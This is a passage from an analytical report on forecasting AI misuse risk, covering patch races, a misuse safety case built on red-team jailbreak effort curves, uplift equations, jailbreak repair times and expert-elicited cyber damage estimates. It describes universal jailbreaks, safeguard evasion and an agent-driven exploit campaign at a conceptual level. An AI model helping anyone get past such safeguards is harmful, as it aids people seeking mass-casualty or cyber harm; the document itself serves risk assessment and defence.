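- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones. This lowers d(t).

The framework helps people find possible measures, but it doesn't show how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the merits of their examples. They argue that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for instance, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful.

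### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use this time to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 then made comparable abilities available to everyone in August. Its developer, Z.ai, had created a much shorter head start by holding back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used the model.

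A well-prepared defender can do a lot in that time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to better methods of directing them and filtering their results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla has full-time security teams and can update its users' browsers over the internet, so many other organisations would find this hard to repeat.

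Some defences take longer than any of the measured lags. A new vaccine usually takes years to develop, test and produce, and hospitals and factories may keep old computer systems for decades because replacing them is expensive and disruptive. Suppose defenders can halve the number of vulnerable systems every three months. After a buffer of four months, 40% are still vulnerable, and after seven months 20%. If halving the number takes two years, the figures are 89% and 82%, so the three extra months help much less. Vaccines are harder still, because they protect nobody until they are ready.

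Defenders can start before the capability appears. In the slow example, adding a year's head start to the seven-month buffer would leave 58% of systems vulnerable instead of 82%. This requires a forecast good enough to justify spending money on a danger that doesn't exist yet, and many organisations will not act on such a forecast.

Defenders can also use faster measures while they work on slower ones. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner may be able to disconnect it from the internet. Before a vaccine is available, suppliers of laboratory materials can check their customers, and governments can stockpile masks. These measures fit the framework of Bernardi and colleagues, because a society that can't yet prevent the initial harm may still be able to reduce attempts or limit the impact. But temporary measures often protect less well than permanent ones.

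Developers could lengthen the buffer by restricting access for longer, but this helps only if the right defenders have access in the meantime, and only until another developer releases a similar model. Z.ai's two weeks gave enough time to fix some urgent flaws but far too little for a hospital to replace its equipment. So the objection is correct for some slow defences, and a forecast covering them should include a period when attackers have the capability and many victims are still unprotected.

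### A race between attackers and patches

A software flaw stays dangerous until the people affected have installed the update that fixes it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A malicious web page could then read files on a visitor's computer. Publishing a fix can therefore raise the risk for a short time, and a faster supply of fixes gives attackers more material to study.

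A simple calculation shows how the race between attackers and patches works. Suppose one attacker is targeting a flaw when it appears, and the number of attackers grows at rate g, so that there are e^(gt) after t days. Patches arrive at rate m, which means that a flaw is still open after t days with probability e^(−mt), and the average patch time is 1/m. The expected number of attacker-days (one attacker working on an open flaw for one day) is

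∫₀^∞ e^(gt) × e^(−mt) dt = 1/(m − g)

if m is greater than g. If m is equal to or less than g, the expected number is unbounded.

| Attackers double every | Attacker-days with a mean patch time of 30 days | Attacker-days with a mean patch time of 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 15 |
| 60 days | 46 | 18 |
| 30 days | 98 | 23 |
| 20 days | Unbounded | 31 |
| 10 days | Unbounded | Unbounded |

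When the mean patch time is 30 days and the number of attackers doubles every 30 days, halving the patch time cuts total exposure to less than a quarter. If the number of attackers stayed constant, it would cut exposure only in half. With a mean patch time of 30 days, total exposure grows without limit if attackers double about every 21 days or faster. Near that threshold, a small error in the attacker growth rate or the patching rate makes a very large difference to the forecast.

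Defenders patch most flaws within weeks, but the few that stay open for many months attract so many attackers that the average is unbounded. In reality the number of attackers is finite. With a cap of 1,000 attackers per flaw, a doubling time of 20 days and a mean patch time of 30 days, the average would be about 267 attacker-days.

Slow patches matter more in real data than in the simple calculation. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024 and found that very long delays were much more common than the calculation assumes. The share of flaws still unpatched fell so slowly over time that any steady exponential growth in attackers would make the expected exposure unbounded, however short the average patch time. The average is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless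 the forecaster also knows how many flaws stay open for a very long time.

### Why speeding up both sides can make things worse

AI can help both attackers and defenders. Yun and colleagues use a queue model to examine whether equal gains cancel out. Flaws join the queue when somebody creates or discovers them, and leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. Defenders have limited capacity, while the rate of attacks grows with the number of flaws in the queue.

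In Yun and colleagues' example, 5 new flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If the arrival of flaws, the attacks and the patching all become four times faster, the average number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. If patching alone doesn't speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

The exploit figures look somewhat low. If 5 flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run, because flaws leave the queue only when they are patched or exploited. The fourfold increase still has the same explanation, which is that there are four times as many flaws, each as likely to be exploited as before. According to the paper's introduction, equal acceleration can raise exploits more than proportionally, but in this example the increase is exactly proportional.

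The result depends on AI making flaws arrive faster. If 5 flaws still arrived per unit of time while attacks and patching became four times faster, defenders could patch 10, and the same model would give fewer than 0.1 exploits. AI may well increase the number of flaws by helping people write more software. But part of the current surge comes from finding old flaws sooner, and that part should shrink as defenders work through them. The data on open-source projects don't show how many exploits to expect, because they include the dates when developers fixed flaws but not when attackers used them.

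Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add growth in the number of attackers, as in the calculation above, and split the defenders' work into discovering flaws and patching them. In their model, attackers arrive independently or follow others already exploiting the flaw, and each leaves after one exploit. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the discovery rate and the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

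Cosandal and colleagues start with attackers who attract others at a rate of 0.40 and leave at a rate of 0.25, so their number grows at 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have a spare patching capacity of 0.20. Both are above 0.15, and the model gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. The researchers then double the rates at which attackers arrive and defenders discover and patch flaws. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, because the rate at which they leave stays the same. Patching easily keeps up, but discovery rises only to 0.50, which is below 0.55, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded.

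This conclusion also depends on what stays fixed. The first two rows of the table below show the paper's results, and the other two apply its formula to different assumptions:

| What becomes twice as fast | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| Arrival of attackers, discovery and patching | Unbounded |
| The same, plus the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves | 6.6 |
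| All of these, plus the arrival of new flaws | 34, but with twice as many flaws |

The figure drops to 6.6 even though attackers exploit flaws faster, because attackers in the model leave after one exploit and then attract nobody else. Real attackers may return or sell their method. Cosandal and colleagues also consider a version in which interest in each flaw fades over time, and there the expected number of exploits stays finite. The numbers in both versions are illustrative, so the paper shows only that equal acceleration can be dangerous.

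Attacks can spread quickly once a flaw is public. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, printer-management software. The agents took control of their first real system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. When attacks move this fast, a defender who needs a week to install a patch gains little from receiving it a day sooner.

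Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed budget does best by making the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. If either discovery or patching has fallen behind, spending more on the other can't keep the number of exploits finite. Their model treats a flaw as closed once the patch is complete, but the Firefox experiment suggests adding the delivery of patches to users as a third step. If attackers can exploit each fix before it reaches users, Mozilla's faster discovery and repair will protect those users less than the number of fixes suggests.

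## Simulating misuse risk over the life of a deployment

A developer that keeps repairing its safeguards still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to stay online. To decide, it needs to estimate the harm per year from test results and know how quickly that estimate could rise. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do both in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which they wrote for a hypothetical developer. The researchers came from Redwood Research, AISI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research programme MATS.

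The case covers novices who try to cause large-scale harm and who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer already knows that the assistant would help such people if it had no safeguards, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the added harm below a threshold. These safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily updates that train the system on newly discovered jailbreaks.

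### From red-team hours to a curve

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of the attack. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them. As each red-teamer works, the developer records the time spent and the number of requests fulfilled so far, scoring every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This gives each red-teamer a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled.

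The developer tests account bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers learn when they would have been banned but keep their accounts. The developer adds a time penalty for each ban, based on how long a second team needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account. It then combines the curves into one and extrapolates it.

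The test also has to adjust the timing of the daily updates, because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request within hours, before the next update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice gains nothing from answers beyond the first three each day, because they spend the rest of the day on other work. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If real attackers can use more than three answers a day, this rule makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

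Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how uneven such curves can be. In a public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight chemical weapons questions past an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. After seven answers, the last one still took at least three more hours. The 50-hour average leaves out the other 335 people, whose curves stop between one and seven answers. A developer would have to guess how those curves continue, and that guess could affect the risk estimate more than the measured hours do.

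### From the curve to a yearly risk

The uplift model converts the effort curve into expected harm. It compares three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and the same assistant with safeguards ("post"). The uplift U is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) × f(t) dt

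R_post = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) × f(t) dt

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t is the time an actor spends on an attempt.
- f(t) is the probability density of that time, which Clymer and colleagues call the willingness to pay.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt of length t succeeds in each of the three situations.

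The integral averages the chance of success over all the lengths of time that actors are willing to spend. Experts on the threat model estimate a, D, f and p_none, and they use capability evaluations to estimate p_pre. The red team's results then give p_post through a fourth equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests an actor makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total number of days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Making r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and E(r) days more with them, after which the actor has the same chance of success.

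The paper prints the equation for R_none with p_pre in place of p_none. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines p_none as the chance of success with no assistant and then never uses it. Safeguards can only add time, so p_post is never higher than p_pre, and the printed equation could never give a positive uplift, even for a dangerous assistant.

Outside defences fit into the same equations by lowering D, p_none or p_pre.

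### A worked example

Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, each requiring 100 answers from the assistant. Without safeguards, a novice gets five answers a day, so an attempt takes 20 days. Only novices who get all 100 answers can succeed, and each of them has a 2% chance. Half of the novices are willing to spend at least 20 days on an attempt, and a tenth at least 80.

Without safeguards, 25 of the 50 actors finish, which gives 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 expected successes a year. If the safeguards add 60 days, only five actors finish, and expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 successes a year would be expected with no assistant, the uplift with safeguards is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 a year.

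| Situation | Days needed | Actors who finish | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Not specified | Not specified | 0.05 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Multiplying by D gives the expected damage. If a successful attack costs $1 billion, the protected assistant adds $50 million in expected damage a year. The misprinted equation would have given an uplift of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented attacks.

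To try other delays, one has to assume how willingness falls between and beyond the two known points. Let the share of actors willing to spend at least t days fall fivefold every 60 days:

S(t) = 0.5 × 5^(−(t − 20)/60)

This gives 50% at 20 days and 10% at 80 days, as before. If the safeguards added 120 days instead of 60, 2% of actors would finish, which means 0.02 successes a year. But a curve that passes through the same two points and then falls more slowly, such as a power law, gives 0.05 successes a year. Data on a few weeks of effort isn't enough to tell which curve is right, and the difference matters for the most persistent actors.

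The figure of 0.02 is also below the 0.05 expected with no assistant, so the uplift is negative again, this time not because of a misprint. The equations assume that actors keep working through the assistant however slow the safeguards make it, but in reality they could switch to the methods they would have used without it. A sensible correction is to prevent p_post(t) from falling below p_none(t).

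The average delay can also be misleading. The paper treats E(r) as a random variable because some people get past safeguards much faster than others. Suppose a fifth of the actors know a working jailbreak and lose no time, while the rest lose 75 days. The average delay is still 60 days, but successes rise to 0.15 a year and the uplift doubles to 0.10. A developer therefore needs the whole distribution of red-team results, including those of the fastest red-teamers.

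### Testing continuously after release

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, red-teamers keep looking for gaps, for months if necessary, with access to the same forums and black markets as novices. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards within a month or, if that fails, restricts access.

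The developer updates the effort curve with each new finding and reruns the uplift model. In the example above, suppose the red team finds a method online that cuts the added delay from 60 days to 30. Then 22% of actors would finish, and the uplift would rise from 0.05 to 0.17 successes a year. The refusal rate on the original test requests might not change.

A developer could instead test at fixed intervals, but would then have to extrapolate the curve cautiously enough to cover anything that might happen between tests. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing because they consider this extrapolation difficult.

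Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a bounty programme that has had more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The UK government says AISI looks for weaknesses in safeguards before and after deployment. But a steady supply of jailbreak reports is not yet a continuous estimate of risk. Participants in Anthropic's programme work on eight fixed biological questions, and a long attack would involve far more requests.

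Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that if the same questions are used for a long time, red-teamers will eventually get requests they have already solved, and that an answer is easier to extract when one knows what it should contain. This would tend to overstate the risk, which errs on the side of caution, but it would also make a real decline in the safeguards harder to see.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

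Even continuous testing protects people only if the developer can act on the results in time. To estimate how much time the developer has, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date and makes all the safeguards useless. Novices begin their attempts at misuse at random times before and after that date. The simulation tracks each novice's progress and averages many runs to show how the yearly rate of harm changes.

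The rate rises gradually because someone who starts an attempt on the day of the failure still has to do all the work it would take with an unprotected assistant. In the paper's illustration, the rate crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears and later settles at a higher level. The developer needs one month to respond in this example, so it can act before the rate reaches the threshold. That month is an arbitrary assumption, which a real developer would replace with its own figure.

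The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. In the illustration, a developer that needs the full month for the repair therefore has at most two months to notice the jailbreak.

How much warning the developer gets depends heavily on how the safeguards slowed actors down before they failed. In the worked example, the safeguards added 60 days to 20 days of work. Actors may have lost this time gradually, because they had to find a way past the safeguards for every request and so got 1.25 answers a day instead of five. Or they may have lost it all at the start, while searching for one jailbreak that would work for every later request.

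In the gradual case, an actor who began 40 days before the failure has 50 answers and needs only 10 more days instead of 40. Others are even closer and finish almost immediately. If the delay came at the start, actors who are still searching have no answers, so they need 20 days from the failure. The table shows the expected successes since the failure in both cases, using S(t) for willingness and assuming no repair.

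| Days since the failure | If the safeguards had held | Delay spread over all requests | Delay all at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.068 | 0.060 |

In both cases, a month is too slow. With a gradual delay, the first 20 days produce about as many expected successes as half a year with working safeguards. The success rate over those days is roughly twice that of an assistant that never had safeguards, because people who started at any time in the previous 80 days all finish within those 20. A repair on day 10 would come before most of these successes, though people would keep the answers they already had.

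These numbers differ from the paper's figure of three months because they come from different inputs. A developer therefore has to run the simulation with its own estimates of how long an attempt takes and how the safeguards delay actors, rather than reuse the paper's figure.

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix needs checking before a developer reuses it. It seems to count earlier progress twice for attempts already under way when the jailbreak appears, which would overstate the risk after a failure. It also appears to record a success on the day the actor's willingness runs out, even if the actor had all the answers much earlier, which would make the threshold crossing look later than it is. These errors would shift the estimated warning time in opposite directions.

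The simulation is a stress test, since it starts from a failure and does not estimate how likely one is. To forecast the total for a year, the developer would also need to know how often universal jailbreaks appear. In the gradual case, a failure that the developer repairs after 20 days adds about 0.04 successes in the long run, not counting actors who would have succeeded anyway. Two such failures a year would raise the yearly total from 0.1 to about 0.18.

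### How quickly developers respond

Anthropic's safeguards report from May 2025 uses much the same reasoning about time. The company expected a novice trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It said it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

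Anthropic supported the shorter estimate with an experiment on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split by date. It generated variations on attacks from the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-alarm rate on one set of advanced science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

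Anthropic also forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no day since May 2025 on which one had been public, so this part of the forecast had held up well, at least for jailbreaks the company could see. But privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. The report doesn't include the size of this delay, which is a necessary input to the simulation.

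In August, Anthropic disclosed a worse problem in its second risk report. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that an internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access, and many of the firms that recruited them screened too weakly to keep out even an unsophisticated malicious actor.

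Anthropic later ran all the conversations through another model, which flagged 1,197. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or red teaming, and a manual review of the remaining 62 found no clearly worrying misuse. The company nevertheless raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from very low to low.

No attacker had to find a jailbreak here, and better red teaming of the public product would not have revealed the gap. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's commitments and the observation that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's own setting had removed them, which suggests that this claim needs its own evidence, such as regular test requests through every way people can access the model.

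Clubic also describes a second incident, in which contractors obtained an access key to Mythos Preview. They had access for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside report and shut it off within 90 minutes. In both incidents, noticing the problem took nearly all of the response time.

### Fast attacks

The argument depends on attacks being slow. If someone with a universal jailbreak can cause large-scale harm in three days, a developer that needs even a week to respond will be too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast attacks as an open problem. Their definition of an attempt excludes anything shorter than two weeks.

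Many cyberattacks are therefore a poor fit, such as the PaperCut campaign, which had its first victim within hours. For such attacks, the developer has to make failures rarer or limit access from the start.

A slow attack can also require the assistant only briefly. In the worked example, an actor might ask all 100 questions on the day the jailbreak appears, save the answers and work from them for three weeks. Repairing the safeguards on day 2 would not help, even though the attack is no faster than before.

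Anthropic says it can't be confident about how much a novice could gain from a single session, but it expects people with months to spend to benefit much more from repeated advice. If that is right, brief jailbreaks offer limited help. With a jailbreak available one day in ten, an actor who needs help on 20 separate days would take about 200 days to get it, while an actor who can ask everything at once needs only one day with a working jailbreak. A trial could test whether repeated advice helps more by giving some participants one long session and others several weeks of access, then comparing how far they get.

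### Which way the assumptions push the estimate

The uplift model assumes a constant rate of attempts, with or without the assistant. This probably understates the risk, because a capable assistant may lead more people to try. If it doubled the attempts in the worked example from 50 to 100, the protected assistant would lead to 0.2 successes a year. The baseline without an assistant would stay at 0.05, so the uplift would triple from 0.05 to 0.15. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the increase in the volume of attacks separately. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract new actors, which would make a failure look less urgent than it is. Strong safeguards could instead reduce attempts by discouraging people.

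If each actor's chance of success is correct, the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. But an average of 0.1 a year could mean a 10% chance of one success or a 1% chance of ten, and ten would be much harder for hospitals or police to cope with. Links between attempts can also change each actor's chance of success. Actors who share methods succeed more often, which the model doesn't account for, while a publicised arrest or tighter controls on materials after one attack could make later attempts fail.

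Considering only time can bias the result in either direction. Safeguards also expose people to identity checks and possible reports to the police, which may deter them more than the lost time does, so the model may overstate the remaining risk. But an assistant may do more than save time, so the model may also understate it. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes the uplift in the misuse it had observed in terms of speed, scale and depth. If an actor can attack more targets or get further into each one, D or the chance of success rises in ways that the number of days saved doesn't capture. Actors can also spend money instead of time. Timm and colleagues put the price of a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models above $14,200, which could still be within a novice's $30,000.

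The red team is supposed to be better at evading safeguards than the average novice, and red-teamers may choose the easiest requests first, while an attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Both differences tend to make the risk estimate too high. The estimate tends to be too low if red-teamers are bored or want the release to go ahead. Clymer and colleagues recommend bonuses for successful evasions, replacing contractors who do much worse than the rest, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer. Even a motivated team may be too small to find the jailbreaks that a very large number of outsiders will find. Letting the team copy outsiders' jailbreaks helps only after those jailbreaks become public.

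The set of requests also has to be representative. The model assumes that actors make the same requests with safeguards as without them, only more slowly. Real actors may switch to harmless-looking questions that the test didn't include, which would make the measured delay too long and the risk estimate too low. This is a particular problem in hacking, because there are many routes to harm and much of the useful help looks like ordinary programming. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially close to legitimate work, reasoning that safeguards that stop those will also stop more obvious ones.

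A developer can make each assumption more cautious, but doing this for all of them could produce estimates that are always far too high. These would lead to unnecessary restrictions, and staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Where the numbers would come from

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where the safety case depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach for developers to adapt to their own threat models and thresholds.

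*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) both cite the safety case. A citation is much weaker evidence of uptake than a developer running the method on a real product, though, and Anthropic's reports show why a company might hesitate. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that the risk of AI helping individuals to make such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Its February 2026 report still used a verbal rating. The report explained that it is hard to tell from test results how much the model would help a real attacker, because the company is unsure how skilled the actors would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and the tests use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

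Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring uplift with human users. Such trials could supply points on p_none(t) and p_pre(t), at least for safe substitute tasks. Trials can't measure how many people will attempt an attack, or how many months they would be willing to spend on it, so a developer has to rely on past cases and expert judgement for a and f(t).

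The unknown number of attempts matters less when a developer only wants to compare safeguards. Both a and D cancel out of the ratio R_pre/R_post, where R_pre is the risk with the unprotected assistant. In the worked example, safeguards cut the risk fivefold whether there are five attempts a year or 500. The developer still needs to estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend, but it can rank two sets of safeguards, or notice that one set is getting weaker, without knowing the number of attempts. It does need that number to tell whether the risk is below the threshold, because the protected assistant in the example leads to 0.01 expected successes with five attempts a year and one with 500.

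## Forecasting risk from expert models and capability trends

Clymer and colleagues' simulation shows how risk rises after safeguards fail, but it needs estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage as inputs. It also holds the assistant's capabilities fixed. Researchers have tried to estimate the inputs by asking experts what a given test result would mean for attackers, and to account for changing capabilities by projecting test results into the future.

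### From a hacking benchmark to yearly damage

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI describe a scenario-based method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. With outside specialists, they applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The second paper defines nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a firm's invoice payments to a state that spies on governments and defence companies.

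In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in its public web software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The researchers divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed the gang has to succeed at every step.

They began with a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Using industry surveys, government reports and past cases, they estimated that a gang spreads through the firm's network 65% of the time, collects the data 90%, stays in contact with its malicious software 90% and encrypts the files 80%. Together, these four steps succeed 42% of the time. Since the whole attack succeeds only 6.4% of the time, the remaining steps, such as getting in and gaining administrator rights, must together succeed about 15% of the time, so AI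 has the most room to raise the risk at those steps.

The yearly damage without AI is then

10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Most of the damage per attack is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. Ransom payments add an average of only $165,000, because about 70% of victims don't pay.

To account for AI, the researchers chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, and how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the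 truth lay between those values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Each run uses only one expert so that if someone expects both many gangs and frequent attacks, both estimates enter the same run. The results of 100,000 runs form a distribution of yearly damage. The table gives the most likely value of each quantity, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

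| Quantity | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.5m) |
| Total damage each year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

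The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is higher. The $102 million for a world without AI comes from multiplying single estimates, so the small gap between the two figures doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. A distribution's peak and average can be far apart. In the distribution the study uses for quantities such as the number of gangs, the average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If the minimum is 0, the most likely value 1 and the maximum 10, the average is 2.3. For the same reason, the 1.6% in the table doesn't mean that AI makes attacks fail more often.

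When the researchers compared averages with averages, AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The estimators argued that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if nothing about the attack has changed, so the narrower ranges probably explain some of the reported fall.

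The most important of the four factors (number of attackers, number of attempts, chance of success and damage) differed between scenarios. In one, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, while in another it mostly made attacks succeed more often. A forecaster who tracked only the chance of success would miss much of the change in risk.

### Who the experts were

The estimates in the table came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had play five different experts for all nine scenarios. They also approached 43 human cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, followed by a discussion and a second round, so the human panel assessed only ransomware against smaller firms.

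On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so three quantities that were each 70% lower would make the total less than 3% as large. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth, because no data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs.

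The human estimates also had problems. An expert who disagrees with the group has a reason to be less certain, so the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

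The benchmarks were also a poor match for some of the factors. Neither measures social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving up access. The researchers tied the size of ransoms to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files, but they conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but hope that publishing the figures will help experts find where they disagree.

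### A network of causes

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that AI pushes cyber risk past a level society considers intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as a model's skill at writing malicious code, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

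A small invented network shows how new evidence changes the estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can write expert-level attack code. If it can, the chance of a major attack this year is 40%, and if it can't, 10%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. A red team then gets the model to produce a convincing attack, which would happen 80% of the time with a capable model and 20% of the time with an incapable one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises to

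(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and the chance of a major attack rises to about 29%.

Experts can estimate the values missing from a table, and real observations can then correct those estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, depending on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks 10% of one kind of attack succeed, and that opinion counts as 20 observations. If 6 of the next 30 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes (2 + 6)/(20 + 30) = 16%. If the opinion counted as 200 observations, the estimate would be only about 11%. Giving expert opinion too much weight can therefore keep an estimate out of date long after contrary evidence arrives.

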